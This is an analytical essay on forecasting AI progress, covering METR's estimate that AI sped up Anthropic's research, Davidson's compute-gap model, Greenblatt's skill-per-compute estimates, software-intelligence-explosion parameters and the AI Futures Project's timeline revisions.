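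According to Cotra's summary, METR replies that several causes may have started the acceleration but AI is probably the main reason it continues. Diminishing returns give this some support, since the benefit of a single new method should fade. But nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's pace after its jump as roughly constant, so a doubled pace can apparently last for a while without much help from AI researchers. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking otherwise. The objection seems good, and 80% looks high as AI's share of the whole year's acceleration, though perhaps not of the latest few months.

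The index also shares a weakness with METR's time horizons, because it consists mainly of well-defined, scorable tasks, which reinforcement learning improves most. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks for this reason, and Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that progress on "messy" work might not have accelerated. An index made up largely of programming and mathematics could rise twice as fast while models' ability to choose a research question improves no faster than before. Bot Mutiny adds that the best models increasingly get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, which would tend to hide progress.

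### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's findings look different. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

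Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). Things may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been speaking more loosely than the company's analysts.

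A company could depend heavily on AI and still show no acceleration. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that progress needs exponentially growing resources to continue at the same speed, so better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace.

OpenAI has reported much more about what its agents can do than about its overall pace. The agents finish nearly half of the shorter research tasks alone but often need help with longer ones. Naam uses OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop is weak, though the company clearly wants it to be stronger. The introduction to Naam's essay reproduces a post by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that says the company ranks AI that can do AI research well above models that sell.

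AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its share of the code explains little of the difference between the companies. The share of work that AI finishes without close supervision is probably a better indicator. At Anthropic, it had reached about a quarter of research and development by August.

### After the first doubling

Naam published his essay in September, about six weeks before METR's report. He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies, but calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

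We can use a simple model to estimate how far METR's result contradicts him. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another *g* times as large. An initial improvement of size 1 then leads to improvements of size *g*, *g*², and so on, so the total pace is 1/(1 − *g*) times what it would be without the loop. The loop sustains itself only when *g* reaches 1. If it needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would speed up progress by 11% to 25%.

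If METR is right about both the 1.9 and the 80%, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7, and *g* is about 0.4. With Tadepalli's 44% it is about 0.3. Either would make the loop stronger than Naam thought, but still too weak to run away. (The central estimates of *r* above 1 in Chan and colleagues' work describe a company that has automated its research completely, which Anthropic has not.)

As AI takes over more of the work, *g* should rise, and the pace will increase faster and faster. At a *g* of 0.4, the pace is 1.7 times the old one, and at 0.7 it is 3.3 times. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect researchers to speed up more and more as models improve, and her naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Some forecasters have already moved their dates earlier because of the report.

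METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. According to Globaia, METR looked at algorithms, computing power and data, but it changed its view of them several times during the work and may have missed some bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted the details.

Greenblatt's formula is a poor guide to this question because it assumes that labour can replace chips without limit. Under the formula, a hundredfold uplift would multiply software progress by 12.6 and the overall pace by nearly six, even if experiment compute grew no faster than before. The assumption hardly matters at an uplift of 3 or 4. At 100, researchers would have far more good ideas than chips to test them, and the real gain could be much smaller. The employee who was still held back by ideas and compute, but no longer by code, may have been describing the start of this.

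METR's evidence covers one company over one year, and the competing explanations predict different results for the next year. If Anthropic simply adopted a training method late, its pace should settle at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's settled after 2024. If a weak loop is responsible, the pace should also stay near twice the old rate, but only while AI's share of the work stays the same. If the gains compound, Anthropic's pace in late 2027 should be well over twice the old rate, and other companies that hand as much of their research to AI should show the same acceleration, including Google DeepMind.

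## How do forecasting models choose their comparison?

Forecasters have gradually moved from comparing AI research with other fields to using trends measured within it. In 2023, Tom Davidson based his estimate of how far AI had to go partly on brain sizes and language benchmarks. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project was extrapolating from records of how much AI speeds up work at one company. Its forecasters' median dates moved later during 2025, mostly because they corrected their model. In 2026, the dates moved much earlier because AI was progressing faster than the model allowed.

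### From brains to tasks

The oldest of these models used the human brain as their comparison. Moravec estimated how many operations a second a brain performs and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 he expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. AI Futures thinks their forecast has held up well compared with what most people expected at the time. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and her median date was 2050.

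Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much effective training compute must increase to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, with each task weighted by its value in the 2020 economy. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
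| Limits of existing AI, and the likely cost of training AI that can do everything | Under 9 |
| How language models improved as they grew | About 5 |
| How ability varies with brain size | About 2 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Possible need to train on long tasks | Over 5 |

The estimate of five orders of magnitude comes from comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times bigger. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would cover the gap, a 90,000-fold increase in total. He also expected AI to solve some language benchmarks with training runs about four orders of magnitude smaller than others would need, and he thought real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

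The estimate of two is based on human brain size and IQ. A 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Using what he calls a heroic extrapolation, he estimated that a brain ten times bigger would add 120 points. He also assumed that a model ten times bigger needs 100 times the training computation.

Like the record of chess, the brain evidence shows only how fast one ability rises with computation. Davidson's gap depends more on how far AI's weakest abilities lag behind its strongest. Suppose the economy has five equally valuable fields, and AI needs one order of magnitude more computation to go from useless to excellent in each. If it starts improving in all five at once, it can do everything within one order of magnitude. If it starts on each field 1.5 orders of magnitude after the one before, it finishes the first field at 1 and the last at 7, so the gap is six. AI crosses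 each field at the same speed in both cases, so the time it took in any one field is a poor guide to the gap.

Davidson accepts part of this objection. He notes that the IQ comparison ignores how much better AI is at some tasks than others, which could let a quite limited AI automate a lot of work. AI's abilities are also uneven within AI research, where it is much better at engineering than at whole projects.

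Davidson converted the gap into years by dividing it by the growth rate of effective compute. From rising human investment alone, he expected growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A gap of two would take two or three years, because companies could cover half of it quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. He then accounted for AI speeding up research as it improves, which cut the time about 2.5-fold. When he ran the whole model many times with varying assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

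Davidson's more serious error was the growth rate. Effective compute has grown by a little over one order of magnitude a year, about twice as fast as he assumed, so four orders of magnitude would take under four years even with no help from AI. According to AI Futures, his model forecast 2040 when he built it, and updating it with newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Standard deviations of skill

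Greenblatt begins where Davidson's gap ends, with an AI that can already do the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each further order of magnitude of effective compute would make such an AI about 1.2 standard deviations better than before, measured against people in the same profession. It would also allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt takes the first figure from several fields:

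- **Exams.** GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on a range of university entrance tests, from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. It had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute.
- **Contests.** OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before, both on Codeforces and on AIME, an American mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the computation of o1.
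- **Go.** AlphaGo Zero gained perhaps two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training. Greenblatt thinks the figure might be nearer one if the program couldn't search ahead while playing.
- **Brains.** The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests two to six.

Apart from brains, these are all fields where a computer or an answer key gives an exact score. Nothing in the list resembles driving. If research taste improves more slowly than exam marks, 1.2 is too high.

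Changing this assumption while holding the rest of the calculation fixed makes a large difference to the result. Greenblatt puts the median employee of a leading AI company about three standard deviations below its best few researchers, and assumes effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows how long AI would take to cover that distance with no speed-up from automated research. The chess row is based on the assumptions that the distance from professional to champion is also three standard deviations, and that covering it takes the 3.4 to 6.8 orders of magnitude estimated earlier from faster hardware alone.

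| Field that supplies the assumption | Standard deviations per order of magnitude | Time from median to best |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.4 to 0.9 | 2.8 to 5.7 years |
| Exams and contests | 1 | 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 | 2.1 years |
| Go | 2 to 4 | 8 to 15 months |
| Brains | 2 to 6 | 5 to 15 months |

The longest time is about 14 times the shortest, even though nothing about AI research differs between the rows. Even the estimates from the two board games don't overlap.

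The unit of measurement also affects the forecast. Greenblatt considers a version in which each order of magnitude improves an AI's rank among professionals 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. In a field of two million people, the median employee at a leading company would rank about 134,000th and the best few researchers about 7th. Moving from the first rank to the second would take 3.3 orders of magnitude, or nearly three years instead of two.

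He suspects that ranks better describe progress near the top of the human range, partly because AI has historically taken a long time to get through it. Above that range, he prefers standard deviations because of Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could train today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, which is more progress than the ranking version would allow.

### Can research outrun diminishing returns?

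A forecaster also needs to know whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. That depends on *r*, the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so if *r* is above 1, the next doubling comes sooner.

With a fixed stock of chips and no other obstacles, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take if the first took one month.

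| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months |

The values in the first and last rows are the ends of the range in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and 1.2 is their median. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. They also expect software progress to jump initially to about eight times its pace between 2020 and 2024.

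No one has observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of *r* come from fields where people did the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects measurements of how long software improvements took to halve the computation needed for the same performance.

| Field | Time for training efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Dota, a computer game | 25 days |
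| Go | 4 months |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months |
| Language models | About 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Image recognition | 16 months |

Forethought, a research organisation, gives most weight to language models because an automated researcher would probably be one. It settles on about six months, between the eight in the table and an estimate of about four for the cost of running finished models. It compares this with the growth in the number of researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

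Small differences in method can change the answer a lot, even within one field. The 16-month figure for image recognition is OpenAI's, while Epoch AI has estimated about nine months. If the growth in researchers implies an *r* of 3 with the nine-month figure, it implies only 1.7 with the 16-month figure. OpenAI's method, which holds the level of performance fixed, probably suits this question better. Part of the faster progress in Epoch AI's estimate came from researchers finding methods that worked only on newly affordable, larger computers, which an explosion driven by software alone would not provide.

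Chess engines have very precise ratings, but these aren't enough to tell whether *r* for chess is above or below 1. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software, and each doubling of hardware speed is worth 30 to 60 points, so its software has doubled in efficiency between 0.8 and 1.7 times a year. If the effort behind Stockfish doubled every year, *r* would be between 0.8 and 1.7. Uncertainty about the growth in effort would widen that range.

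Research effort is harder to measure than results. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, also gives estimates of *r* on both sides of 1. For language models, they counted papers on natural language processing, which leaves out relevant work from the rest of AI. This can make *r* look too high or too low, depending on whether the omitted work grew faster or slower than the counted work.

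Several estimates that agree may also share a source. Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and Forethought's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The data also come from years when the number of researchers and their supply of chips were both growing, and no field provides evidence of what happens when the number of researchers grows a hundredfold without more chips.

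### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. A supplement forecast when AI would match the best human coders, without using another field as a comparison. One version extended METR's trend in time horizons until they were long enough for the whole job. This gives January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon comes sooner than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling takes the same time.

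For the stages after that, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to make each advance without AI and then divided by how much AI would speed them up. They cited games as one reason to expect that people would need years rather than decades.

Many news reports later treated 2027 as the group's central forecast and compared it with newer medians. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario was meant to show what its writers thought most likely on the main points, and that it is debatable whether this meant the median or the mode (the single most likely year). At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The table gives their later medians for that milestone, mostly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since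 AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers, and a conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
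| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New measurements of coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The changes look even bigger over a longer period. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast implied a median of about 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

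### The AI Futures Model

The model that AI Futures published in December 2025 moved the date for a superhuman coder back by almost five years, from January 2027 to December 2031, with every assumption at its median value. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it fully automates coding. The old model had wrongly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much partly capable AI helps. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, counting experiment compute as a limit on research, and revised estimates of how time horizons grow each added about a year. None of the change came from a comparison with another field.

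For the period after coding is automated, the model did rely on other fields. Its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves was based on how quickly AI moved through the range of human performance on other measures.

This had a large effect. In AI 2027, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, if better taste is the only thing driving progress, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before in the median case. Ten doublings then take 26 times as long as the first one, compared with about three times under the old assumption. AI Futures attributes most of the change to the new estimate of how fast taste improves. It was very unsure of the result, since each doubling was still faster than the last in 38% of its simulations.

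The model's date for automated coding depends on a different guess, the time horizon at which an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every four months, that adds nearly three and a half years to the forecast.

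*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved its forecasts for automated coding earlier. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and new models had kept up the faster trend since 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. His median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

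### Measuring the speed-up directly

In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast automated coding. One extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group preferred, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

Kokotajlo's version of the uplift forecast needs three numbers: an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. The time left is therefore

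5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months,

where *u* is today's uplift. With *u* = 2 this is 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028.

The forecast is much less sensitive to the threshold than the time-horizon forecast is. Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 delays the date by only about five months. But the forecast is very sensitive to today's uplift, which METR's trials showed is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as a rough lower bound, based on METR's second trial, which puts the date in spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey, which puts the date in September 2027.

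The forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave very similar dates, and Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance. He considers the agreement some reason to be more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

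The group also replaced some of the information about taste that it had borrowed from other fields. After seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research, Lifland made his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves about a tenth higher. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher than Lifland's, so he didn't change it.

### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows progress. They arrived at dates in several ways:

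| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations in the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
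| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least trust. The simulations that survive the filter were very unlikely under the model, and in them AI usually has the taste of a median researcher at the company by September 2026. Keeping only those in which AI had sped up progress by just 1.2 times in May gives later dates. The model probably has a flaw, since it made the surviving simulations so unlikely, but Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what the flaw is. The straight-line forecasts are simpler, and most of them leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

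Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people changed their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, a labour uplift of 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about trades like this. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to have the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

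That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI's question assumed its researchers would still have GPT-5.2. The answer measures the gain over a model that was already useful in December 2025, not the gain over working without AI. It still suggests that the uplift of 12 reported by Anthropic's staff is too high to use without adjustment.

Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks even though its published results on automating research resemble OpenAI's more than METR's description of Anthropic. If AI research labour were already the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

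Other forecasters fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance. Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless cars because he expected them too soon, now predicts very rapid progress within a year.

### What forecasters still have to assume

Forecasts based on trends inside AI research, such as time horizons or uplift, are easier to correct than an analogy to chess because their predictions can be checked this year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By August, with more data, the group put it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Nobody could have graded Davidson's four orders of magnitude this way,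 because people don't agree on when AI passed 20% of cognitive tasks.

Lifland's median forecast, though, moved four years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then roughly seven years earlier within the next ten months. Someone who had compared AI research with driving throughout would have made neither change, but would also have ignored the fastest growth in AI's time horizons so far. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes, as it did in 2026, but the 2025 revisions came mostly from mistakes in the model, and the 2026 model may contain mistakes too.

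These trends can also carry over assumptions from the comparison with games. Extending time horizons or the capabilities index until AI can do a researcher's whole job assumes that AI improves just as quickly at work that computers can't score. People who compare AI research with driving dispute this. Uplift, the amount AI speeds people up, is a better measure in this respect because a programmer's day includes that work, but most uplift figures come from people estimating their own speed.

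Extending a forecast from AI research to other fields requires a separate assumption. The forecast that AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028 treats the tasks outside AI research as a further stage of the same progress. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research, and that progress in other fields may have to wait for data that companies can collect only slowly. This is Davidson's problem of the gap between fields, which can't be measured using trends from inside an AI company.

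Other fields are also still the only source of evidence about progress beyond the best human. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they beat the champions. However, the rules of a game always provide a way to tell a stronger player from a weaker one, while an AI lab has a limited number of chips for testing which of its researchers is right.
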